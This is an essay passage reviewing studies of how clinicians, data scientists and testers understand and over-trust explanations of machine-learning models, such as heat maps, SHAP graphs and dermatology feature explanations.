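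This result counts against heat maps, but it isn't a fair test of feature statements in ordinary words. A doctor can't learn from a highlighted patch of bone that the model is using the patient's age, but could learn it from the sentence "the model diagnoses pneumonia in anyone over 80". Few doctors would probably accept the model's advice after reading that, though the experiment didn't include such a sentence, so this remains a guess.

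Some evidence from dermatology suggests that professionals do better with explanations in their own terms. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built a system that justifies its diagnosis of a skin lesion by naming the features dermatologists look for and showing where they are. *Dermatologist-like Explainable AI Enhances Trust and Confidence in Diagnosing Melanoma* (2024) reports that, among 116 clinicians, these explanations increased confidence and trust but didn't make diagnoses more accurate than the system's advice alone did. *Dermatologist-like Explainable AI Enhances Melanoma Diagnosis Accuracy* (2025) reports a later experiment with 76 dermatologists, whose accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explained system than with a standard one. This gain is small, each dermatologist saw only 16 images, and the earlier experiment found no gain. The increase in confidence is therefore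 better established than the increase in accuracy, although accuracy matters more to patients.

Even developers, who know how models work and can run further tests, can misread feature statements. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools and then surveyed 197 more. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed readable models like those Caruana's team used for pneumonia. The data scientists tended to trust both too much, and few could accurately describe what the graphs represented. Some took the mere existence of a graph as a sign that the model was ready to use.

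*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, asked people to act as quality testers for an animal classifier and decide whether it was fit to sell. Some versions had serious defects, such as recognising the background instead of the animal. Participants received feature attributions along with the model's answers, but they judged the model mainly by whether the answers were right, so they would have passed a model whose defect didn't yet produce wrong answers.

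These developer studies are several years old and cover graphs and heat maps, so they don't show how an engineer would fare with a written statement like the lender's. But they suggest that the lender should test its engineers' understanding before relying on it. It could ask them what score an applicant with two missed payments and a long history would get, then run the model to check their answers.
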